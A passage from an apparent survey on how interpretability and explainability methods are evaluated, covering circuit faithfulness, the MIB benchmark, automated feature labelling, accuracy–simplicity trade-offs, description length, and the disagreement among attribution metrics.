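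Faithfulness scores also depend on the prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a GPT-2 circuit found on sentences about two people scored 0.07 for faithfulness on similar sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three. Because the circuit scored so low even on similar sentences, this is only weak evidence that good circuits fail on other kinds of sentences.

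### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, fixed many of these choices so that researchers could compare methods for finding circuits. The benchmark replaces the signals outside a circuit with those from a specified altered prompt. It measures performance by the logit difference and calculates faithfulness with the formula above. To avoid depending on one circuit size, it tests circuits with between 0.1% and 100% of the model's connections and combines the results in two scores:

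$$CPR = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad CMD = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here f is faithfulness and C<sub>k</sub> is a circuit containing a share k of the connections. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well the circuits do the task, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits' behavior is from the model's, so 0 is best.

Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.2 at almost every size, and another's have 0.9. The first method has the better CPR (about 1.2 to 0.9, where higher is better), but the second has the better CMD (about 0.1 to 0.2, where lower is better). CMD better measures how faithfully a circuit accounts for the model, because a circuit that outperforms the model must have left out something that lowers the model's performance.

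Both scores give large circuits a lot of weight. Circuits with more than half of the connections take up half of the range of sizes, while those with up to 10% take up only a tenth, although people would find the small ones easier to understand. *Slaying the Hydra* gives small circuits more weight when it combines its scores.

The table shows some of the benchmark's results for the task with Mary and John. The first column comes from a model built to contain a known circuit. It gives the chance that a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it, so guessing should score 0.5 on average.

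| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Replace each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Estimate from slopes, varying the input | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Estimate from slopes, varying internal signals | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Compare signals without intervening | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Methods that estimate each connection's effect from the model's slopes, as integrated gradients does, did best overall. Measuring each effect exactly did best on GPT-2 but worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because the method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and because testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. A method with a good CMD on one model may therefore not find the right connections in another.

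Methods that used altered prompts to find circuits also beat those that used averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the benchmark evaluates circuits with altered prompts.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports further improvements from a later competition on the benchmark. Combining several methods helped, as did discarding parts whose effects were unstable.

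A circuit that matches a model also makes the same mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore calculates agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. If a model is right on 90 of 100 prompts and a circuit is right on all 100, they agree on 90% of the prompts. But the circuit reproduces none of the model's errors, so it can't explain them.

The second part of *MIB* tests whether researchers can find a particular concept inside a model, such as the carried 1 in an addition. While the model works out 17 + 25, the test replaces the signal that supposedly represents the carry with the same signal from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If researchers have identified the signal correctly, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that have the expected effect.

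Mueller and colleagues searched the language model Gemma-2 for the signal that represents the position of the right answer in multiple-choice science questions. A method that learned the signal from examples of the concept scored 76% on average across layers. Unprocessed neurons, the individual numbers in the activation vector, scored 63%, and SAE features scored 54%. For the carried 1, the scores were almost equal, at 31%, 33% and 32%. The fairest comparison is between neurons and SAE features, because the same procedure selected both. It gives no sign that translating the vector into features helped.

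### Written labels for neurons and features

A label describes what a neuron or SAE feature responds to, such as "positions in American football". A large SAE has too many features for people to label, so a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes the label. A formula then scores the label.

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 XL and scored the labels by simulation. A language model receives only the label and a passage, and guesses how active the neuron is at each token. The score depends on how well the guesses correlate with the real activations. If the real values for five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the guesses are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.97, so the label gets a nearly perfect score even though the guesses missed the weaker response.

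Detection is a simpler test that has since become standard for SAEs. The judge, another language model, reads the label and predicts which passages activate the feature, and the score is the judge's accuracy. The usual source for detection is *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which also describes a variant called fuzzing. In fuzzing, certain words in a passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the label fits all of them.

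Korznikov and colleagues tested each feature on 50 passages that activated it and 50 random ones that didn't. This test can easily miss that a label is too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to the position of tight end, but its label is "American football". If two of the 50 random passages are about football, the judge makes only two mistakes and the label scores 98%. If all 50 of the non-activating passages were about other aspects of football, the label would score 50%, no better than guessing.

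Detection scores also need to be compared with 0.5, the score expected from guessing. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a score of 0.866 for neurons in a model designed to be easier to interpret, and 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary model with the same predictive performance. The paper calls this a 43% improvement, but the first score is 0.366 above chance and the second is 0.105 above, a difference of about three and a half times.

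*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested whether scores change when the data recording which inputs contain a concept is altered. Many common metrics gave the same score even after massive changes. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in label scores to choices in the labelling and scoring procedure.

Newer tests are designed to catch labels that are too broad. *From Input to Output* (2026) measures how many of a feature's activations a label covers and how well the label excludes cases just outside the concept. It combines the two scores with the harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. A label with 100% coverage that rejects only 20% of the outside cases scores 33%, whereas an ordinary average would give 60%.

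### Whether a label describes what the feature does

A neuron can be active whenever a concept appears without influencing what the model writes about it. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, therefore tested the labels from Bills and colleagues by checking whether each neuron was active for all text about the concept and no other text, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model used the concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect. These were individual neurons in an old model, so the result doesn't show how well labels work for SAE features.

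More recent work scores the two questions separately. *SAEExplainer* (2026) computes an input score by having a language model write new passages from the label and checking whether they activate the feature. It computes an output score by amplifying the feature while the network being explained generates text, then doing the same with two random features. A judge reads the label and picks which of the three sets of texts came from the labelled feature, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

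*From Input to Output* reports a method that scored 91.4% for describing what activates a feature, but only 66.7% for describing what the feature does to the output. The percentages come from different tests, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much harder the second task is. The output score also depends on which language model acts as the judge; two models agreed on 87.1% of the pass-or-fail decisions.

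*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which asks AI agents to find features for given concepts, gives a clear example of the difference between a feature that correlates with a concept and one that affects the model's output. Several agents, including Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, chose features whose activity correlated with Portuguese text, but amplifying those features had no effect on how Portuguese the model's answers were on any of six prompts. Amplifying the feature GPT-5.6 Sol chose did change the output.

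A causal check may matter less when the aim is only to find features good for steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, the selection procedure worked nearly as well without its output score, a result that surprised the researchers.

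## Why succinctness and accuracy do not make one objective

Researchers choosing between explanations usually want one that is both short and faithful, but these aims tend to conflict. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues point out in *Explaining Explanations* (2018) that one can always explain a neural network with perfect accuracy by listing all its parameters and operations. For ResNet, a popular image classifier, the list would have about 50 million parameters and, for a single photograph, about 10 billion operations. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of these, usually including some that affect the output.

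Succinctness doesn't always conflict with accuracy. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) describe lower complexity as only "sometimes at odds" with fidelity. An explanation of the lending model, f = 3a + 2b + c + 2ab, can leave out the pension without losing accuracy, because the formula never uses it. Leaving out anything else makes the explanation less accurate for some applicants.

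### Putting a price on size

The standard way to combine two aims is to add them up with a weight. Rudin and colleagues write the training of a readable model as

$$\min_{f}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f, z_i) + C\,P(f)$$

where f is a candidate model and the z<sub>i</sub> are the n training records. The loss ℓ measures errors in predicting the true answers, and the penalty P could be the number of features the model uses. They also allow absolute constraints, such as a ban on certain features. The constant C sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for a lower penalty.

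LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses a similar objective for explanations:

$$\min_{g \in G} \; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here the model f is fixed and g is a simple substitute for it. L measures how much g's outputs differ from f's on altered copies of the input x, with more weight (π<sub>x</sub>) on copies close to x. Ω(g) is the complexity of g, for instance the number of non-zero coefficients. There is no separate C, but someone still has to decide how large Ω should be relative to L. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set a maximum number of words, which is equivalent to making Ω zero up to the limit and infinite beyond it.

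Rudin and colleagues give two ways of choosing C. One is cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. This selects the C that gives the most accurate predictions, so it favours a small model only if being small reduces errors, regardless of how easy the model is to read.

The other way is to ask what trade-off the user wants, which varies between users. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who needs a fairly short list in which every item affects the decision, with a scientist studying how proteins interact. The scientist may be willing to read a much longer explanation and would rather check some false leads than miss a real one. Sokol and Flach similarly suggest giving doctors and patients different levels of detail. The objective contains no information about these needs, so choosing C requires a value judgement from outside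 the mathematics.

C also has units, which in the lending example are points per feature. If the lender reported scores in hundredths of a point, C would have to be 100 times larger to select the same explanation. A value that worked in one study therefore can't simply be reused in another.

### A reasonable option that no weight selects

Suppose an explanation for the applicant with all four features names only some of them. We measure its accuracy by resetting the other features to zero and running the model. The model's score with all four features is 8. The table shows the most accurate explanation of each length.

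| Features named | Output | Gap | Total cost | Lowest total when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 8 | C is above 3.5 |
| Income | 3 | 5 | 5 + C | never |
| Income, savings | 7 | 1 | 1 + 2C | C is between 1 and 3.5 |
| Income, savings, payment record | 8 | 0 | 3C | C is below 1 |

Naming income alone never minimizes the objective, whatever the value of C. If C is below 4, naming income and savings gives a lower objective value, and if C is above 3, naming nothing does.

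But income alone is a sensible explanation for a letter with room for only one reason. It is also on the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option dominates. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Income alone dominates savings alone, which is equally short but leaves a larger gap of 6. Nothing dominates income alone, because every more accurate explanation is longer.

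The weighted sum misses this option because of the bonus for having both income and savings. Naming income reduces the gap by 3 points, and adding savings reduces it by 4 more, so any penalty per feature low enough to justify naming income also justifies adding savings. Without the bonus, the gaps would be 6, 3, 1 and 0, and each length would be the best choice for some C.

The measure of error also affects which explanations a weighted sum can find. If we square the gaps, they become 64, 25, 1 and 0, and income alone has the lowest total when C is between 24 and 39. Squaring doesn't change the model, the explanations or the Pareto front. Someone who uses squared error because it is the default is also choosing which explanations can be found, probably without noticing.

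### Reporting the whole curve

Gilpin and colleagues recommend judging an explanation method on the whole curve from its simplest explanation to its most accurate, instead of at one point. Their reason is partly ethical. They consider it fundamentally unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users can't understand its limitations, so they think users should be able to ask for more detail. Substitute models suit this approach because a researcher can measure both their size and their agreement with the original. For example, DeepRED turns neural networks into decision trees that match them closely, but the trees can be quite large, which a score for agreement alone wouldn't reflect.

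If two methods' curves cross, the curves don't show which method is better overall. Suppose another lender gives 3 points for a steady job and 8 points for having both a deposit and a guarantor, and an applicant has all three. One method ranks the job first, so its gaps for zero to three features are 11, 8, 8 and 0. Another ranks the deposit and the guarantor first, so its gaps are 11, 11, 3 and 0. The first method is better for someone who will read one reason, and the second is better for someone who will read two.

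If we reduce each curve to the area under it, as the deletion and insertion tests do, the first method gets 21.5 and the second gets 19.5. The second scores better only because the area weights every length about equally, which is another choice of weights.

### Fixing one criterion and optimising the other

One can avoid choosing C by limiting one criterion and optimising the other. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, allow an explanation at most k features. For an input x that the classifier labels positive, they solve

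$$\max_{z \subseteq x} EP(z) \;\text{ subject to } |z| \le k, \qquad EP(z) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \Pr(M \mid z)}\, f(z, m)$$

where z is the set of features the explanation shows and m stands for the values of the rest. The expected prediction, EP, averages the model's output over the values that the hidden features are likely to have, given the ones shown.

If the four lending features are independent coin flips, EP is 3.5 with no features shown, 5.5 with income, 7.5 with income and savings, and 8 when the payment record is added. Setting the limit k to 1 gives income alone, which the weighted sum never produced. In general, a suitable limit can reach any point on the Pareto front.

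This method still requires a measure of sufficiency. Wang and colleagues also considered the probability that the decision stays the same when the hidden features vary, or SDP. If the lender approves scores of 5 or more, SDP is 50% when only income is shown and 100% when savings are shown too. They preferred EP because SDP treats a narrow approval like a comfortable one and is very hard to compute. EP does, however, provide a minimum for SDP:

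$$SDP(z) > \frac{EP(z) - T}{U(z) - T}$$

Here T is the approval threshold and U(z) is an upper bound on the output, given the features shown. The minimum is (7.5 − 5)/(8 − 5), or 83%, for income and savings, and 17% for income alone. Both minimums are correct but well below the true values.

In a test of the method on records of adults' incomes with 11 features, explanations that guaranteed the decision needed 39% of the features on average. Explanations with only two features, or 18%, kept the decision the same with an average probability of 95%. Accepting a little uncertainty therefore made the explanations less than half as long. But the probability had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across people, so it was below 95% for some of them.

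Wang and colleagues also compared their method with Anchors, which looks for sufficient features by testing altered copies of the input. They used images of handwritten 3s and 5s and set Anchors a target of 95%. Anchors' explanations reached only 66%, while their method's reached 86% with the same number of pixels. However, the test favored their method because it drew the hidden pixels from the same learned distribution that the method had used to choose its explanations.

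The distribution is the easiest of the remaining choices to overlook. If 95% of the lender's applicants had savings, then even with the same formula, naming income alone would preserve the decision 95% of the time. If income and pension always occurred together in the records, pension and savings would score as well as income and savings. Wang and colleagues break ties by choosing the features with the more common values, but these two sets are equally common, so their method could choose pension, even though the model ignores it.

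Setting the limit also takes judgement. Wang and colleagues fixed the length because people can easily set a maximum number of features. Their method can instead find the shortest explanation above a chosen EP, but they say a good threshold isn't always easy to choose. With the length fixed, a user has to decide how many features are too many instead of what a feature is worth, which is at least easier.

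### Counting bits

The minimum description length principle prefers the explanation that takes the fewest bits to send to someone else. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply it to sparse autoencoders. The sender transmits the active features and the receiver rebuilds the activation vector from them, with an error below some tolerance. An upper bound on the length for each token is roughly

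$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where L<sub>0</sub> is the number of active features, D is the number available and B is the number of bits used for each feature's strength. The log<sub>2</sub> D bits say which feature is active, so a larger list makes each active feature more expensive to name.

An autoencoder for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on average, needs about 1,405 bits (65 × (7 + 14.6)). Sending the original 768 numbers at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair because the autoencoder keeps only 93% of the variance.

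They also consider, as an extreme case, a useless dictionary with a separate feature for every possible 128-token text, which gives an L<sub>0</sub> of 1. They calculate a length of 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006. They multiplied the 7 bits by the 1,999 needed to name the feature instead of adding them. The ordinary autoencoder's description is still shorter, but by much less.

Even that result depends on counting texts that never occur. With one feature for each token in a dataset of a billion tokens, the formula gives only 37 bits per token, so the useless dictionary would score best. The full definition of description length prevents this by also counting the bits needed to send the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave those bits out of the formula because, for a dictionary of fixed size, they become negligible as the data grows. But a dictionary with an entry for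 every token grows with the data and adds another 5,376 bits per token.

A sparser dictionary, with a lower L<sub>0</sub>, can have a longer description length. Suppose two properties, A and B, are each present half the time. An autoencoder could have one feature for each property, or three features: "A only", "B only" and "both".

| | Active features, on average | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: A and B | 1 | 2 |
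| Independent: A only, B only, both | 0.75 | 2.43 |
| Both present 45% of the time: A and B | 1 | 2 |
| Both present 45% of the time: A only, B only, both | 0.55 | 1.57 |

L<sub>0</sub> always favours three features. Description length seems more sensible because it favours two when the properties are independent and three when they usually occur together.

However, these lengths assume that the sender encodes each feature separately. A code that used the relationships between features would need the same number of bits for either dictionary (2 in the independent case and about 1.47 in the other case). So the preference for one dictionary comes from encoding features separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues do this because people can't keep track of every combination of features and need to understand each one alone. That is an assumption about human readers, and it doesn't follow from the principle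 of minimum length.

In one experiment, autoencoders of different sizes reconstructed handwritten digits with the same error. The one that gave the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser versions had features resembling whole digits, and denser versions had small fragments or dots. The strokes look like useful parts, but this is a visual judgement on a very simple dataset.

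Someone also has to choose the error tolerance and the number of bits per strength, which must be high enough to keep the error within that tolerance. The number of bits per strength can change which autoencoder needs fewer bits in total. At 4 bits per strength, the GPT-2 autoencoder needs 1,210 bits, while an invented one with 400,000 features, 55 of them active, needs 1,244. At 16 bits per strength, the invented one needs fewer, at 1,904 compared with 1,990.

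The choice of language has the same effect on written explanations. If the lender's staff already use the word "established" for applicants with both income and savings, they can describe the bonus in one word, but an outsider needs a definition first. In information theory, this difference is at most the length of a dictionary, because the sender can always include one, but for a short explanation the dictionary may be longer than the message. Fewer words also don't always mean less effort. In Lage and colleagues' experiment with rules about aliens, naming a new concept slowed people down more than writing it out.

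### Measuring the length of a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests explanations of a network's internals by using them to prove that the network works. A good explanation should make the proof short and its guarantee strong. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this method as directly optimising accuracy and simplicity.

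Researchers trained 151 small language models to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that one component of the models paid more attention to larger numbers and another copied the number receiving attention. A proof may rely on this explanation, but it has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. For the lending applicant, the worst case is that every unnamed feature is zero, so the guaranteed score is 0 with no features named, 3 with one, 7 with two and 8 with three.

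| How the proof works | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Separate the model's components and check each exhaustively | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

At the other extreme, an empty proof guarantees nothing. The second proof is about 4 million times more compact than the first, and its guarantee is less than 5 percentage points weaker, which most people would accept. The third is 16 times more compact than the second, but its guarantee is 25 points weaker. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the guarantee is for, so someone must decide how to weigh compactness against the strength of the guarantee, just as with the penalised objective.

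A weak guarantee may also come from the proof rather than the explanation. Gross and colleagues found that switching off a part of the network that their explanation ignores left the average accuracy practically unchanged, at 99.93%. But a proof must allow for the possibility that such parts cause errors. Small worst-case errors then accumulate from one component to the next, which they identify as a key obstacle. The choice of proof technique also affects the guarantee. Leaving out one mathematical method reduced the third proof's guarantee from 70.2% to 34.9%, with about the same number of operations.

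Proof length is also a poor measure of what a reader would experience. Gross and colleagues count the operations needed to check a particular model and ignore the written argument, because it is tiny in comparison. But people would read the written argument, not 2 million operations. Proof length therefore measures how much checking an explanation saves, which is useful for verifying models but doesn't show whether the explanation is easy to understand.

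### Optimising four criteria at once

Schneider and colleagues searched for models on the Pareto front of four criteria instead of combining the criteria into one score. The criteria were predictive error, the share of features used (NF), the share of feature pairs that interact (NI) and the share of non-monotone features (NNM). The researchers searched with an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly alters and recombines promising settings for XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The settings include which features to use, which may interact and which must have a monotone effect.

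They tested it on 20 yes/no prediction tasks, ten times each, against an Explainable Boosting Machine, an elastic net (a linear model that can drop features), a random forest and ordinary XGBoost. They tuned all of these competitors except the random forest, but only for predictive performance. Every method had eight hours on one processor.

On average, the search found a model that dominated the random forest in 81% of runs, the Explainable Boosting Machine in 46%, XGBoost in 40% and the elastic net in 30%. The table shows some results for predicting high-ozone days from 72 features. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random high-ozone day above a random ordinary day, so guessing scores 0.5.

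| Model | AUC | NF | NI | NNM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, one feature | 0.802 | 0.014 | 0 | 0 |
| Search, five features | 0.878 | 0.069 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Search, highest AUC | 0.906 | 0.431 | 0.148 | 0.431 |
| Random forest | 0.839 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Elastic net | 0.894 | 0.792 | 0 | 0 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.902 | 1 | 0.008 | 1 |
| XGBoost | 0.915 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The five-feature model dominates the random forest, so there is no reason to choose the random forest on these criteria. Choosing among the remaining models in the table requires weighting the criteria, and the data don't determine which weights are right. Adding up error (1 − AUC), NF, NI and NNM with equal weights favours the five-feature model. Halving the weight on error favours the model with one feature, and XGBoost wins only if error gets roughly 200 times the weight of each other criterion.

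The search's advantage is partly due to the design of the comparison. Schneider and colleagues calculate NNM from training constraints, so they count every feature used by the random forest, XGBoost or the Explainable Boosting Machine as non-monotone. The values of 1 in the last column follow from this rule and were not measured. Schneider and colleagues also tested a set of models from each search but only one from each competitor, which gave the search more opportunities to score well by chance.

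In a fairer comparison, a standard program tuned XGBoost for all four criteria but couldn't directly choose features, interactions or monotone effects. The new search did better overall, losing only on some tasks with few features. This is good evidence that the search finds better trade-offs between the four criteria, but the experiment had no participants, so it doesn't show whether people understand the resulting models better. Schneider and colleagues say experts still need to check whether a model's structure makes sense.

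### Whether readable models have to predict worse

Schneider and colleagues say that choosing a readable kind of model typically reduces predictive performance, but Rudin and colleagues say there is no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They argue that most methods predict about equally well on tables of meaningful features, and that some image networks have become much more interpretable without losing accuracy. They also say that in real projects, people who can read a model find mistakes in it and in the data, and fixing those mistakes improves predictions.

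Rudin and colleagues do accept that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, particularly in extremely small models. They can hold both views because they don't equate interpretability with sparsity. In the ozone data, for example, a model with one feature has an AUC 0.113 lower than XGBoost's, but a model with fewer than half the features has an AUC only 0.009 lower.

*Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) argues that interpretability and accuracy trade off exactly when no interpretable model has an error within a small margin of the best model's. Restricting the choice of models can never improve the best available score on the same measure, but it needn't make that score noticeably worse.

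Whether a model can be both accurate and interpretable depends on how one defines those terms. Say "interpretable" means using at most five features of the ozone data. With a margin of 0.01 in AUC, none of the models that Schneider and colleagues report is both accurate and interpretable, so there appears to be a trade-off. With a margin of 0.04, the five-feature model is both, and the trade-off disappears. People who disagree about the trade-off may simply be using different margins or definitions.

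This dispute concerns predictive accuracy, and a researcher can avoid the trade-off by choosing a different model. Someone explaining an existing model can't do that. Suppose the payment record doesn't help predict whether borrowers repay once we know their income and savings. Then the shorter formula g = 3a + 2b + 2ab should predict repayment at least as well as the lender's formula f, so the lender could use g instead. As an explanation of f, however, g is wrong by one point for every applicant with a clean payment record. If the lender approves scores of 4 or more, g wrongly predicts a rejection for someone with a regular income and a clean record but no savings.

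The same applies to COMPAS, a formula for predicting reoffending. A court could replace it with the very sparse tree that seems to predict about as well, but a defendant couldn't learn from the tree why COMPAS gave them a high score last year.

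## Whether the measures agree with each other and with people

Shanklin and colleagues need only one small model to prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse one another's rankings.

### A proof by example

Their model has four yes/no features, and it outputs 20 for the input to explain, which has all four. Removing a feature means setting it to 0. Removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. With only two features present, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4.

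The table shows scores for three attributions. Infidelity uses all four numbers and removes one feature at a time, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two features with the largest numbers.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
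| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best in one column. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) has an infidelity of 0 because its numbers equal the four drops in output. But features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of 1, so its sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19, the worst of the three. Keeping only features 2 and 3 gives the highest output, 7, and removing features 3 and 4 lowers the output the most, from 20 to 1.

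The model isn't especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its output. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree here because the features interact. In a model without interactions, such as 3a + 2b + c, keeping only the selected features preserves as many points as removing them loses, so the two measures always rank selections the same way.

Infidelity can disagree with them even then, because it also depends on the sizes of the attributed values. For an applicant who has all three features in 3a + 2b + c and a fourth that the model doesn't use, the attribution (3, 1, 2, 0) has an infidelity of 0.5, which is better than the 3.5 for (6, 4, 2, 0). But (6, 4, 2, 0) does better on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, because it correctly ranks a and b as the top two features.

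The proof shows that these conflicts are possible, but experiments are needed to find out how common they are.

### How often the measures conflict

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their tests from psychology. Psychologists can't look up a person's true level of anxiety, so they check whether a questionnaire at least gives consistent results. This consistency is called reliability. A test must be reliable to be valid, meaning that it measures the intended property, but reliability doesn't guarantee validity.

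In one study, researchers trained a network on small photographs, which it classified with 86% accuracy, and made heat maps with four attribution methods and an edge filter. They scored the maps with AOPC, removing pixels from most to least important and then in the reverse order. They also scored them by the correlation between each pixel's importance and the change in output when only that pixel changed. They replaced removed pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

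One of their tests asks whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order for every image. It uses Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. If the observed disagreement is a quarter of what chance would produce, alpha is 0.75.

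Another test checks whether the scores of different methods rise and fall together from image to image. The last test checks whether different metrics agree on maps from the same method.

Tomsett and colleagues found that scores varied widely and depended on details of the calculation. The metrics could be unreliable for individual maps, and they didn't all measure the same thing. The method with the best average score may therefore not produce the best map for a particular photograph, which matters to anyone who needs a single decision explained.

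Low reliability doesn't always mean that a metric is inaccurate, though. One attribution method may be better for photographs of ships and another for photographs of frogs, and an accurate metric would then rank the methods differently for each. High reliability doesn't show that a metric is accurate either, since a metric that ranked methods alphabetically would have an alpha of 1.

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) explains why someone might still want both kinds of consistency. A stable ranking makes it easier to choose a method for future images. If a metric is supposed to identify images that are hard for the model, it should identify the same ones whichever attribution method it scores, because the model is the same.

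These kinds of reliability are easy to confuse with agreement between metrics. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) scored explanations of a model's uncertainty with eight metrics. Most metrics ranked the methods consistently across samples, but "inter-method agreement" was low. They conclude from this that no single metric is enough. If they use that term as Tomsett and colleagues do, it compares attribution methods under one metric, so a low value wouldn't show that the metrics conflict.

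*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents a much larger comparison, a benchmark called LATEC. It applies 20 metrics of faithfulness, stability and complexity to 17 attribution methods, on photographs, medical scans and three-dimensional shapes.

Klein and colleagues tested whether metrics for the same property gave each method ranks that were significantly closer together than random ranks. With 17 methods, random ranks have a standard deviation of about 4.9 places. On the image datasets, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP. They agreed in only about 27% of cases for four other methods, including occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn. Changing the network or dataset had little effect on how much the metrics disagreed.

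The 27% is low but better than chance, since random ranks should pass about 10% of the time at the 10% significance threshold Klein and colleagues used. Failing the test also doesn't prove that the metrics disagree, because the test can easily miss moderate agreement when there are only a handful of ranks to compare.

The three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues suspect they were wrong. All three gave maps from Grad-CAM and similar methods higher complexity scores than the other maps, although these maps usually show one compact region and look less noisy. The cause may be the same as with the climate maps, since the metrics treat each pixel separately. This shared flaw could also explain why they agreed.

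Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting each method's average rank together with the spread of its ranks. This is better than relying on one metric, and the spread shows where the metrics disagree about a method. But the average weights every metric equally. At least five of LATEC's faithfulness metrics remove the highest-ranked parts of the input first, so the average favours methods that do well on that kind of test.

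*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement. It used 17 metrics to compare 13 attribution methods on eight datasets, for models that read documents using the words, page layout and image together. Several of the faithfulness metrics agreed moderately or strongly with each other, as did several of the complexity metrics. Infidelity and monotonicity did not agree with the other faithfulness metrics, and the paper calls them unreliable.

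Part of this agreement may come from the study's design. Saifullah and colleagues converted every explanation to the same units, whole words and image patches, which removes one source of disagreement. Occlusion scored as the most faithful method overall, but it measures importance by covering part of the input and recording the change in output, which is nearly what many faithfulness metrics do. A metric that disagrees with the majority could be wrong, but it could also differ because the majority share a bias.

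### Testing the metrics themselves

Correlations between metrics can't show which one is right. Researchers try to address this with meta-evaluation, which tests a metric in situations where they know how its score should behave.

MetaQuantus, which Hedström and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests a metric by making small or disruptive changes to the input or the model. Small changes shouldn't affect the metric's results much, but disruptive ones should. For each kind of change, MetaQuantus checks the individual scores and the ranking of the attribution methods, then averages the four results into one number.

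The alphabetical metric would pass the checks for small changes and fail those for disruptive ones, so MetaQuantus detects a fault that Krippendorff's alpha misses. But a metric can respond to the right changes and still measure the wrong property. For instance, if scrambling a network spreads its heat maps over more pixels, entropy will change even though it doesn't measure faithfulness. The assumption about small changes can also fail. For the lender that uses a different rule on either side of $30,000, a $20 change in income can completely change the correct explanation.

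Another approach is to give the metrics a correct explanation and see how they score it. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2025), Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover did this on artificial images, using decision trees, whose reasoning they could read directly. Even the best metric's scores were about 30% away from what they expected for a perfect explanation. They concluded that the metrics aren't reliable enough for real use.

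That conclusion depends on what a perfect explanation should score. The Shapley attribution for the lending model, f = 3a + 2b + c + 2ab, is calculated correctly but gets 0.97 instead of 1 on faithfulness correlation because the model has an interaction between a and b. A metric that gives correct explanations imperfect scores can still be useful if it gives wrong explanations worse scores.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested the rankings directly. They also proposed a new metric, which rebuilds the model's predictions from the explanation. The explanation supplies a curve c<sub>j</sub> for each feature, showing how the output changes with the feature's value, and the metric adds the curves up:

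$$g(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_{j} c_j(x_j)$$

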